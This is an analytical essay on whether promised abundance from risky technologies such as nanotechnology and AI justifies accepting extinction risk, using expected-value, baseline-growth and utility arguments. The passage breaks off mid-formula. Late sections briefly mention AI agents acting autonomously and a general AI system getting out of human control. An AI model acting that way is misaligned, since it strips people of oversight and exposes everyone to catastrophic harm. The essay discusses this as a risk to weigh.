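# Should Promised Abundance Count in Favour of Risky Technologies?

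## What is being weighed, and where the argument began

Since the 1980s, some engineers and technology writers have described machines that could make food, housing, medicine and energy so cheap that no one would have to go without. Several of them have also warned that these machines could kill everyone. Suppose they are right on both points, and that a society can still choose whether to build the machines. Does the prospect of abundance give it a reason to accept some risk of human extinction, and if so, how much?

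In this report, *material abundance* means a state in which goods that meet physical needs cost so little that no one has to go without them. A *transformative technology* is one that people expect to change living conditions at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild.

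*Baseline growth* is the rise in living standards expected without the risky technology. It matters because a technology should be credited only with what it adds. If severe poverty would disappear in eighty years without the technology and in thirty with it, the technology adds the fifty years of relief in between. The relief after year eighty would have come anyway.

The question developed in a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The promise of abundance dates from a 1986 book, and the best-known dispute over it took place in a few essays published in 2000.

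### The promise

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that would put atoms where a designer wanted them and so build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He argued that they would bring abundance by shrinking each component of a product's price.

Labour costs would disappear first, since building more assemblers takes no human work once one replicating assembler exists. Capital costs would follow. Drexler expected the stock of machines to double many times a day, and ten doublings multiply a stock a thousandfold, so only demand and resources would limit the amount of equipment. Most products would consist of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon, which are plentiful in dirt and air. Assemblers would also build solar collectors to supply the energy. A production system could fit in a closet and would retain its waste atoms.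 Most taxes are a percentage of the price, so they would fall with it. Drexler relied on "technical AI systems", which would do only engineering, to lower the cost of design, which might otherwise stay high. He looked to space for whatever ran short on Earth, and estimated that a single asteroid could provide enough raw material to cover the continents a kilometre deep.

He wrote that everything will keep some cost, because people will always value matter, energy, information and human service, and that growth will meet real limits in the long run. But he claimed that for a long era before then, "even vast wealth will seem virtually free" by present standards.

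A later book, *Unbounding the Future*, which Drexler wrote with others, applied the idea to poor countries. Its eighth chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Providing the Basics and More*, describes equipment cheap enough for the poor to buy or for aid agencies to give away. Some of it could make more equipment, so the poorest countries could skip the dirty stage of industrialisation. The chapter mentions that these countries often have governmental problems, but leaves those aside as another story. This is a significant omission, because cheap goods end want only when they reach the people who lack them. The previous chapter, *The Spiral of Capability*, also notes that engineering does not settle every cost, since factory space should be cheap by today's standards but the price of insurance will depend on the state of the law.

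*Engines of Creation* also has a long section on dangers. If people could avoid nanotechnology but could not control it, Drexler wrote there, "sane people would shun it". The remark comes straight after his account of the coming wealth, and he did not suggest that the wealth would make up for the danger. But he thought military advantage alone would make assemblers almost inevitable, so the task was to control them. He thought the promise of abundance would help, because people who see how much they stand to gain will cooperate more readily in avoiding the dangers.

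### The case for giving the technologies up

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the book in the 1980s and, by his own account, felt calm afterward. If nanotechnology was going to solve so many problems in due time, he felt less pressed to solve them himself. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its section on dangers.

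In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) explained why he had come to worry about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, all of which can involve things that copy themselves. A bomb blows up once, whereas a single replicator can become many. And unlike nuclear weapons, the new technologies would not require rare materials or large facilities, so small groups or individuals with the right knowledge could cause destruction on an enormous scale. His examples included an engineered plague and "gray goo", the nickname for runaway replicators that consume the living world, perhaps after only a laboratory accident.

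He relied on other people's estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Neither estimate is based on a record of past cases, and neither isolates the risk that developing one particular technology would add, which is what someone deciding whether to develop it needs to know.

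Joy accepted almost all of the promised benefits. He repeated the claims about cheap solar power, cures for cancer and products that would cost no more than wood, and he agreed that the technologies could lengthen and improve lives. But he thought these benefits did not justify the danger. He wrote that, as a matter of common sense, there is "a limit to our material needs", and he doubted that people should run so high a risk of total destruction to gain more knowledge and more things. He also drew on the Dalai Lama's view that material progress is not the key to happiness. Economists express a related idea with *utility*, a number for how good a life or an outcome is, which rises more and more slowly as a person gets richer.

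Joy's remedy was *relinquishment*: deliberately not developing the technologies judged too dangerous, and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He had also considered colonising space, but that would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it could attack the biosphere itself. His precedent for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which international conventions on biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. He admitted that verification would be harder this time because the new technologies have large commercial markets. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to company laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would have to be willing to report violations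 even if doing so harmed them personally.

Joy later repeated this diagnosis in a talk that Peterson quotes in *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*. He argued that more technology cannot solve the problem, because a very small number of people would still be able to abuse unlimited power. He asked instead for better policy, including the use of markets, to steer towards "a lower-risk place".

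### The replies

Kurzweil's forecasts had prompted Joy's alarm, and he accepted most of what Joy said about the dangers. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to Joy's remedy, relinquishment. Max More objected in stronger terms in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling relinquishment both unworkable and "ethically appalling". The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits.

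Part of their case concerns what the world would forgo. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that researchers are cancelling bioengineered treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same techniques. He pointed out that much of humanity still lives as precariously as nearly everyone did two centuries ago. Billions of people suffer illness and starvation, More wrote, and he could not reconcile deliberately prolonging that with any plausible ethics. He also called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that kills people one at a time and draws no protest.

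Both replies mention food and goods, but most of their examples are medical, such as cancer, blindness, deafness and ageing. A reader could therefore accept everything Joy said about the limit to material needs and still think relinquishment would be a very great loss. Kurzweil also argued that abandoning these technologies would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a country that stops falls behind only if its rivals continue. If all countries stopped together, the loss would be the forgone growth itself. The fear of falling behind explains why people will race, but not how much the world gains from the race.

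Kurzweil also argued that people two hundred years ago would have thought it mad to live beside today's nuclear arsenals, yet few people now would go back to the short, disease-ridden lives of that time. The comparison shows that a trade-off can look worse beforehand than in hindsight. But the only people who can now judge this one are those for whom it has turned out well so far, and sanitation and antibiotics did not depend on building the arsenals. Kurzweil would probably dispute the last point, because he held that the benefits and dangers of technology are too entangled to separate.

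The rest of their case is about enforcement. It was obvious to More that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies with massive civilian and military uses, when governments had failed even to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. Kurzweil argued that nanotechnology has no single programme to shut down, because it grows out of miniaturisation across all of industry. He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. Both men were willing to give up specific things. Kurzweil called this "fine-grained" relinquishment, and his examples include a guideline against machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and a design in which replicators must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He thought that he and Joy disagreed about how broad a relinquishment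 is feasible and desirable.

If the enforcement argument is right, the value of abundance hardly matters. According to More, partial relinquishment would raise the risk of disaster by disarming the responsible. Someone who believes that should reject partial relinquishment even if cheap goods are worth nothing. Abundance can change the decision only where refusal or delay is possible and would make people safer. Joy's example of biological weapons shows that states sometimes refuse, but it is weak support for a refusal on the scale he wanted, because there was no consumer demand for those weapons.

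### The argument in premises

With the question of enforcement set apart, the argument for accepting the risk looks like this:

1. The technology can meet everyone's physical needs.
2. Unmet physical needs are a grave harm.
3. A large enough benefit can justify a risk, even a risk of catastrophe.

Therefore, people have a reason to accept some risk from the technology in order to meet those needs.

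Physical scientists criticized the claim that the technology can do it (premise 1). The *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an exchange between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley, is about whether assemblers are physically possible. Joy's essay quotes an economic objection to the same premise from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until people could not afford the necessities of life and died out. Drexler had treated those inputs as nearly free. Moravec added that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while, so his objection is to assuming that productive machines are enough by themselves.

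Hardly anyone denies that hunger and sickness are grave harms (premise 2). Joy's remark about the limit to material needs concerns how much good the technology would do once people have enough, so it doesn't contradict the premise, though it may seem to. The limit makes further goods a poor reason to risk death if people already have food, shelter and medicine, but it is irrelevant to those who have none of these, so More's appeal to the billions in want is a fair answer. Joy also quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", while expressing revulsion for him. It imagines a benevolent elite that satisfies everyone's physical needs but leaves them without purpose or freedom. The passage is also consistent with premise 2, because it disputes only the idea that people whose needs are met must be living well.

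Joy believes that some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue, which counts against premise 3. He may mean only that the risk is too large for this benefit, or that no benefit could justify a risk of this kind, however low its probability. On the second reading, premise 3 is false for such risks.

There is also a gap between the premises and the conclusion, because the premises leave out what would happen to the unmet needs without the technology. Drexler observed that average wealth per person had long been growing, in poor countries as well as rich ones, and he presented assemblers as an acceleration of that trend. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, a blog post from 27 years after his book, argues that his basic conclusions also fit a future in which technology keeps improving at its current rate for a few more centuries. The post offers a guess that the world had by then come 10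 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no noticeable acceleration. If slower and safer growth would meet the same needs, taking the risk would only meet them sooner. That could still matter a great deal to people who would otherwise die poor.

### Expected value

Joy and his critics disagreed about probabilities and about what is worth having, but did not write out a calculation that separated the two. The standard way to do this is to calculate the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 100 pounds on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 50 pounds.

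For the technology, let A stand for the value of the future with abundance, B for the value of the future with baseline growth only, and p for the probability that developing the technology ends in extinction. Count extinction as zero, and suppose for simplicity that refusing carries no risk of its own. Developing the technology then has the higher expected value when

(1 − p) × A > B, which is the same as p < 1 − B/A.

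The *acceptable-risk threshold* is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. To use invented numbers, if the baseline future is worth 100 and the abundant one 120, the threshold is 1 − 100/120, or about 17 percent. If baseline growth turns out better than expected and the baseline future is worth 115, the threshold drops to about 4 percent, although the technology is as good as before. At a risk of 30 percent, the figure Joy took from Leslie, the abundant future would have to be worth about 143 against a baseline of 100 to break even.

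More came closest to arguing in these terms. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. He did not dispute the form of this reasoning, and conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and required little sacrifice. But he denied both conditions, because he thought relinquishment had practically no chance of success and would mean billions of lives full of avoidable suffering.

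The formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and people will choose different values for A and B depending on how much they think extra wealth improves a life and whose lives they count. Some will also refuse to use the formula for this purpose.

### Three positions

One way to tell the possible answers apart is to ask whether a person would accept more risk if the promised abundance were twice as good as expected.

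Some people hold that abundance can justify large risks, and their best argument is the number of people now in need. Among the writers discussed here, More comes closest to this view. He said that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might still be the wrong choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. But he was defending the search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress, not cheap goods.

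Others would accept slightly more risk. They think abundance deserves only a little weight, either because extra goods do little for people who have enough or because most of the gain would arrive anyway. Joy's remark about material needs fits this view.

For some people the answer would not change at all, because they think abundance should not enter the decision. They may believe that no one has the right to risk other people's lives for a gain of this kind, or that survival comes before living standards. Joy sometimes writes this way, and Drexler's sentence about sane people sounds similar, but neither man explicitly stated a principle that would rule out the trade.

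The first step in choosing among these positions is to subtract the growth expected without the technology, since only the remainder can count in its favour. The next is to consider how much that remaining wealth is worth and how much risk it could justify. Longer lives need a separate count, because a person can have enough goods and still want more years. Waiting also needs its own comparison, because Joy and his critics mostly argued over whether to build or to refrain. The last steps are to consider who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed to it, and then to examine the decisions that scientists and governments have already made about dangerous technologies and the one they now face over AI.

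## Step one: subtract the growth that would happen anyway

Joy and his critics never put a figure on B, the value of the future with baseline growth only. The strongest argument against the gamble is that B is very large. Over the past two centuries, most of humanity has moved from bare subsistence to longer, healthier and much richer lives, without assemblers or superhuman machines and without accepting Leslie's 30 percent chance of extinction. If growth continues at roughly the same pace, it will eventually supply much of what Drexler promised, so the benefit of the technology would mainly be getting those things sooner.

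### The record

For most of history there was hardly any growth to subtract. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates Human Progress summarises, put annual world income per person at about $800 in the year 1 and about $1,140 in 1800, in 2011 dollars. The early figures are rough reconstructions, but they imply a rise of only about 40 percent in eighteen centuries. World income per person is now more than ten times its level in 1800.

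The United States has the best-known long record. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) reports that American living standards have risen about 18-fold since 1870, or roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. He adds that Americans are now about 50 times better off materially than people in the least developed countries, who live not much better than most people did through most of history.

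Health improved along with income. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023 (Our World in Data, *Life expectancy*). The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the rise, and life expectancy in 2023 was still slightly below its 2019 level (World Health Organization [WHO], 2026). Much of the long-run gain came from fewer children dying. Sweden began keeping population statistics in 1749, and they show that 40 percent of Swedish children born in that era died before the age of 15 (Our World in Data). The figure was about 45 percent in France and about half in Bavaria. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, which is under 4 percent of the roughly 130 million born each year.

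Extreme poverty has fallen almost as far. The World Bank defines it as living on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices in each country. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, estimates that about 60 percent of the world's population lived below that line in 1950 and about 10 percent do now, though he warns that the early figures are extrapolated from sparse surveys. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people at around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. Older articles often give lower counts because the Bank raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025, and the change alone added 125 million people to its estimate (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025).

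### Counting only the difference

Suppose a technology raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. Jones uses 10 percent as his example for AI, and says he chose such a high value to give AI the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, income multiplies 55-fold in 40 years. The average American would then be as many times richer than today as the United States now is than the poorest countries.

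Ordinary growth would cover the same distance more slowly. At 2 percent a year, income rises about 7-fold in a century and 55-fold in about 200 years. The technology therefore brings the 55-fold rise forward by about 160 years. More generally, if income grows at a steady rate b without the technology and g with it, an m-fold rise comes sooner by

ln(m) × (1/b − 1/g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of 55 is about 4, and 4 × (50 − 10) is 160. Smaller gains come forward by less. A 7-fold rise arrives about 80 years sooner and a doubling about 28 years sooner.

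A lead of 160 years could still be worth a great deal, but how much depends on what happens after the burst of growth. In year 40, people would be 55 times as rich as today with the technology and 2.2 times as rich without it, so the technology would have made them about 25 times as rich. If income then stayed flat, ordinary growth would catch up around year 200, and the technology would have added nothing to the income of anyone born later. If income instead kept rising at 2 percent, every later generation would keep the 160-year lead.

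Jones's simplest model leaves out this subtraction. It assumes that a society that never uses AI stays at today's level of consumption forever, so the entire 55-fold rise counts as a benefit of AI. That simplification is reasonable for Jones's purpose, which was to isolate a few economic forces rather than to forecast. But if consumption would also grow without AI, the acceptable risk would be lower than the model's figure.

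### Growth is made of new technologies

But growth itself depends on adopting new technologies. Americans grew richer at 2 percent a year because they adopted engines, electricity, synthetic chemicals, antibiotics and computers, and some of these were dangerous. The Haber-Bosch process, which takes nitrogen from the air, gave the world both cheap fertiliser and plentiful explosives. Even Joy wrote that the Industrial Revolution "has immeasurably improved everyone's life". His own examples of technology going wrong come from the period of fastest progress, when overuse of antibiotics bred resistant bacteria and campaigns against malaria bred mosquitoes that could survive DDT. A society that had refused every invention with a dangerous side would not have grown at 2 percent a year.

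This is a good reply to someone who wants to refuse risky technologies in general, but a weaker one to someone who wants to refuse only those that might end humanity. Resistant bacteria can kill many people, but the survivors can look for new drugs. A rule against extinction risks alone would have allowed nearly everything that made Americans richer. Joy did not want to stop everything either. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care.

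The 2 percent figure is an average over 150 years in which one major technology after another arrived, so projecting it forward means assuming that another technology will add as much to growth this century as electricity did in the last. That technology may well be AI, which Jones thinks could raise living standards by more than electricity or the internet did. If so, part of AI's contribution is already included in the 2 percent, and the right baseline is the growth of a world that has refused AI, which would be slower by some unknown amount.

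Refusing one technology may also slow others. Joy's essay gives an example that we can now check. Until 1999, he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to run into physical limits around 2010. He then learned that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, had become practical, and he came to expect another 30 years of progress. On that view, a society that gave up nanotechnology would also have given up much of the future progress in computing and everything that depends on it.

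Chips did keep improving after 2010, but molecular electronics contributed little. Manufacturers went on shrinking silicon transistors with better lithography, the printing of circuits with light. The world lost little when the molecular route failed to deliver, because engineers had another one. This helps the case for refusal only slightly, since modern lithography also works at the scale of nanometres and a broad ban written in 2000 might have covered it. The size of the knock-on loss depends on how narrowly a society can define what it gives up, as Kurzweil pointed out when he argued for fine-grained relinquishment. If an overly broad refusal cut growth from 2 percent to 1.5, a 55-fold rise would take about 267 years, and the technology would bring it forward by 227 years instead of 160.

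### Whether growth will continue

Some economists doubt that 2 percent growth would last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to sustain a given rate of progress. They found that chipmakers came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain Moore's law as they had needed in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in agriculture and medicine, and the economists estimated that across the American economy it halves about every 13 years. Growth held steady only because the number of researchers rose fast enough to compensate.

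The number of researchers cannot rise forever if the population does not. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones worked out what would happen if the population shrank. In a simple version of his model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers and starts at 2 percent a year, while the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. Total future growth is then 0.02/0.01 = 2 in logarithms, so income levels off at e², or a little over 7, times its starting level. If ideas also become harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and his co-authors estimated, income does not even double. In either case, ordinary growth would never produce a 55-fold rise, and a technology that could do so would deserve nearly all the credit.

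This calculation is about a distant future. The United Nations, in its 2024 projections, expected the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s. Until then the number of researchers can increase faster than the population, as more people in China, India and Africa get the education that research requires. Birth rates could also recover. But the model shows how much depends on the baseline, as the following figures do for a 55-fold rise, with growth of 10 percent a year under the technology:

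| Growth without the technology | Years to a 55-fold rise | How much sooner the technology brings it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | about 133 | about 93 years |
| 2% a year | about 200 | about 160 years |
| 1% a year | about 400 | about 360 years |
| 0.5% a year | about 800 | about 760 years |
| Growth fades to nothing | never | the rise would not happen otherwise |

The speed of the technology matters less than the baseline growth rate. If the technology made everyone 55 times richer overnight instead of over 40 years, its lead over a 2 percent baseline would grow only from 160 years to 200. Cutting the baseline from 2 percent to 1 would add 200 years to the lead. The debate over whether AI could produce growth of 10 or 30 percent is therefore about the less important number, at least for this purpose.

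The evidence of a slowdown is awkward for anyone who wants safe growth, because the worse the outlook for ordinary growth, the more a society stands to gain from the kind of AI that worries people most. If human researchers are the bottleneck, machines that do research are the obvious remedy. Jones estimates that ordinary methods could produce 10 percent growth only if the number of researchers grew at least five times as fast as it does, and he observes that this limit might disappear once machines can produce ideas.

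### People the average leaves out

World income can double while hundreds of millions of people gain nothing, so the baseline growth for them may be close to zero. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019. If it had kept falling as it did between 2000 and 2013, 243 million fewer people would be poor today.

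According to Mahler, the decline stopped because the countries that were reducing extreme poverty fastest have almost eliminated it, while more than half of the people who remain extremely poor live in countries where poverty has increased over the past ten years. Populations are also growing by nearly 2.5 percent a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor, five times as fast as elsewhere. Mahler calculates that if every country stays on its present path, the world's extreme poverty rate will rise from about 10 percent to about 15 percent by 2050, putting more than 600 million additional people in extreme poverty.

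A wider measure of poverty supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports on a United Nations index that counts people who lack things such as adequate housing, sanitation, electricity, food and schooling. The index put 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, 51.5 million more than the year before. But only 13 of the 108 countries had new data, and the UN attributes much of the increase to population growth. Thirty-three countries have halved their poverty rates in the past 15 years. The figures are therefore weak evidence that life is getting worse in the typical developing country, though they are better evidence that the number of poor people will not keep falling by itself.

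Even under the more hopeful forecasts, poor people face a long wait. In January the World Bank (2026) projected that the economies of sub-Saharan Africa would grow by 4.3 percent in 2026 and 4.5 percent in 2027. With population growth of about 2.5 percent, that leaves about 2 percent per person. Someone who lives on $1.50 a day and shares fully in growth at that rate will reach the $3 line in 35 years. At 10 percent growth, it would take seven years. The 28-year difference is most of a working life, and many people would die during it, so it is false to say that they would reach the line anyway, even if their country's average income does.

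This is the best of the replies, and the one More was trying to make when he wrote of billions in want. But it requires the technology to help people whom ordinary growth has failed to help, and the reasons growth failed them make this doubtful. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 percent by 2050. All but ten of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption, and seven suffer from all three. Cheap machines would not end a civil war, and a militia that can seize a food convoy can also seize the equipment that makes food. The governmental problems that *Unbounding the Future* left aside are a large part of why so many people are still destitute.

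Child deaths offer a test of how quickly very cheap goods spread. According to WHO, most of the 4.9 million deaths of children under five in 2024 were preventable with proven, low-cost measures such as vaccines, treatment for severe malnutrition and skilled care at birth. The goods these children needed were already close to abundant, in the sense that they cost very little. Deaths under the age of five have fallen by more than half since 2000, which shows that cheap remedies do reach a great many people. But the decline has slowed by more than 60 percent since 2015, and children in fragile and war-torn countries are nearly three times as likely to die before they turn five as children elsewhere. A new technology that made food and medicine cheaper still would probably help in the same uneven way, unless it also addressed the governments and wars that keep existing goods from arriving.

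### Redistribution

Growth is not the only way to meet everyone's physical needs, because the rich could pay for them. Even if the 811 million people in extreme poverty had nothing at all, giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $890 billion a year. Jones puts consumption in the United States at around $40,000 per person, or roughly $13.5 trillion in total, so the transfers would equal less than 7 percent of it. The true cost of filling the gap would be lower, because poor people do have some income and a dollar exchanged for local currency usually buys more in a poor country than in the United States, though delivering the money would add some cost. The physical demands are also small. The World Bank estimates that ending extreme poverty would add less than 5 percent to global emissions.

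The estimate is much higher for a more generous standard. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, live on less than $8.30 a day. By the same method, raising them to that level would cost at most about $11 trillion a year, which is most of what Americans consume annually. Even $8.30 a day is far from the material abundance that Drexler described. Redistribution could end destitution at a modest cost, but it could not give everyone a life of plenty, and it does not increase what the world can produce.

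There are other safe measures besides transfers. The World Bank thinks poverty could fall by nearly half if poor workers earned about as much as comparable workers who are not poor. WHO estimates that each dollar spent on child survival returns up to twenty dollars in social and economic benefits.

One objection is that the rich have had the money for decades and have not handed it over. Whether this matters depends on who is deciding. A laboratory deciding whether to build a dangerous machine cannot order governments to raise their aid budgets, so it should compare the machine with what governments will actually do. But if the question is what humanity should do, it seems odd to excuse a risk of extinction because the people taking it refuse to share. Philosophers have a related dispute about individuals. *Possibilists* say that what a person ought to do now depends on the best she could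 do later, while *actualists* say that it depends on what she would in fact do later. An actualist can count the relief of poverty as a benefit of the technology even where redistribution would have been cheaper and safer.

The actualist then has to be equally realistic about whether people would share what the technology produces. People who will not give up a few percent of their consumption to end hunger may not share what their machines make either. Drexler's supporters can answer that people share more readily when it costs them less, and that sharing very cheap goods takes little generosity. That is plausible for goods that cost almost nothing to make and deliver. But vaccines are already so cheap that price alone does not explain why some children go without them.

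### Narrower machines

Another substitute would use advanced technology but leave out the dangerous part. Drexler's technical AI systems were an early version. He extended the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that AI could develop as a large collection of task-specific services, without needing a single agent that pursues its own goals.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from AI systems that combine high intelligence, generality across many tasks, and autonomy (the ability to act without close human direction). He regards a system with only one or two of these properties as a tool that people can keep under control. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for instance, is extremely capable at that task but can do nothing else. Aguirre proposes that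 governments stop companies from building systems with all three properties, mainly by limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model and by imposing strict legal liability on developers. He argues that tools could still deliver most of what people hope for from AI, including new medicines and faster science.

If he is right, the subtraction makes a large difference. Suppose, hypothetically, that tools doubled growth from 2 percent a year to 4. A 55-fold rise would then take 100 years. A general system that produced 10 percent growth would bring it forward by 60 years rather than 160, and only those 60 years could count in favour of the extra risk.

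The main doubt is whether tools can do so much. Gwern Branwen argued in an earlier essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a human to act on it, so an agent that acts for itself will be faster and more profitable. Agents can also learn more efficiently, he argued, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. If so, companies would have a constant incentive to turn tools into agents, and a society that kept to tools would give up growth every year. The 4 percent figure could then be much too high, particularly if Jones is right that the great acceleration would come from machines that take over research itself, which seems to require generality and some independence.

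The argument is stronger for growth in general than for basic needs. Research on a malaria vaccine or a hardier crop has a definite goal, and people can check the results in trials before they use them. A tool that halves the time this work takes is valuable even if an agent could shorten it by more. People also already know how to make most of the goods that poor people lack. A general system might be essential to making rich countries 55 times richer and still add rather little to what narrow tools, aid and competent government could do for someone living on $1.50 a day.

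Narrow tools are dangerous too, and their dangers also need subtracting. A program that designs proteins for medicine might also help somebody make the engineered plague that Joy feared. Keeping AI narrow does little to stop a person who wants to misuse it. A general system adds the possibility that the machine itself gets out of control, so the right comparison is between that extra danger and the growth the system would bring beyond what narrow tools could achieve.

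## Step two: ask how much further wealth improves a life

The extra consumption that remains after subtracting ordinary growth can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how much people already have. A family's first tonne of grain in a year keeps several people from starving. The second lets them feed animals, brew beer and survive a bad harvest. They can only hope to sell the hundredth, and nobody will buy it if their neighbours also have a hundred tonnes. Drexler's machines would bring some people their first tonne and others their hundredth, so a figure such as "55 times richer" means little until we know how rich people are to begin with.

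### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. The prediction was bold for the Depression, and it was about right. On Maddison's figures, British income per person had already reached about 3.7 times its 1930 level by 2001, 29 years before the hundred years were up.

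Keynes then asked what people would want once they were that rich. He divided human needs into absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them brings a sense of superiority. Relative needs may have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living. But Keynes thought that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would rather devote their energies to other things. Without major wars or much population growth, he concluded, humanity could solve its "economic problem" within a century. Joy later made the same point in his remark about a limit to material needs.

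Keynes also suggested that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough to satisfy the urge to work. The working week never became that short. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the later productivity gains. Perhaps people's absolute needs were larger than Keynes thought, in which case further wealth is still worth a lot. Perhaps people kept working to keep up with one another, in which case making everyone richer at once does little to improve their lives. Or perhaps the gains never reached the people who would have chosen more leisure.

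He thought growth would still have a purpose when the rich had enough. He wrote that it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

### Two utility curves

Economists express the falling value of extra wealth as a curve that relates utility to consumption. Jones uses two standard forms, in which c is a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average:

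- logarithmic utility: u(c) = ū + ln c
- constant relative risk aversion: u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ above 1

The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. The risk-aversion coefficient γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar is divided by 2 to the power γ, so it halves when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and drops to a quarter when γ is 2. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* gives an example that fits the logarithmic curve, in which a sum spent on raises for people earning $40,000 a year should do 100 times as much for happiness as the same sum spent on raises for people earning $4 million. If γ were 2, it would do 10,000 times as much.

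Suppose today's consumption is 1 and today's utility is 6. Under logarithmic utility, ū must then be 6, and a 55-fold rise in consumption adds ln 55, or about 4, which brings utility to about 10. Every doubling of consumption adds about 0.69, however rich people already are, so utility has no ceiling.

When γ is 2, the formula simplifies to ū − 1/c, and ū must be 7. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to utility, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125. Even endless doublings would add only 1 in total, so utility approaches a limit of 7, which is why economists call it bounded.

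| Consumption | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 7 times | 7.95 | 6.86 | 6.49 |
| 55 times | 10.01 | 6.98 | just under 6.5 |
| Infinite | no ceiling | 7 | 6.5 |

The ceiling makes the subtraction in step one more important. If γ is 2, the 2.2-fold rise from 40 years of ordinary growth would alone lift utility to about 6.55, more than half of the gain that any amount of wealth could bring. A technology that made people 55 times as rich over the same period would add another 0.43, compared with 3.2 under logarithmic utility.

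Readers can test these curves on themselves with a coin toss that permanently doubles their consumption on heads and halves it on tails. Someone with logarithmic utility would be indifferent. Someone with a γ of 2 would refuse, and would accept an even chance of losing half only if the prize for heads were infinite. At a γ of 3, even infinite wealth would not be enough. These preferences may seem too cautious, but logarithmic utility has odd results too. It implies that an American who consumes $40,000 a year should be indifferent to a toss between $2.2 million a year and about $730 a year for life.

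All of these curves need adjustment before they are used for the world's poorest people. If γ is 2, utility falls below zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $16 a day. Taken literally, this means that the 3.7 billion people living on less than $8.30 a day would be better off dead, which is absurd. Jones fitted the curves to an average American and used them mainly to study gains from that starting point. They show what more wealth is worth to people who already have plenty, but they are unreliable for the very poor.

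### The value of a life-year

The starting utility of 6 comes from the value of a life-year, which economists infer from the choices people make between money and small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying in return for $1,000. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Jones takes $10 million as a typical value for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

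The ratio is above 1 because the last dollar a person spends in a year does much less good than the first. Jones defines it as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

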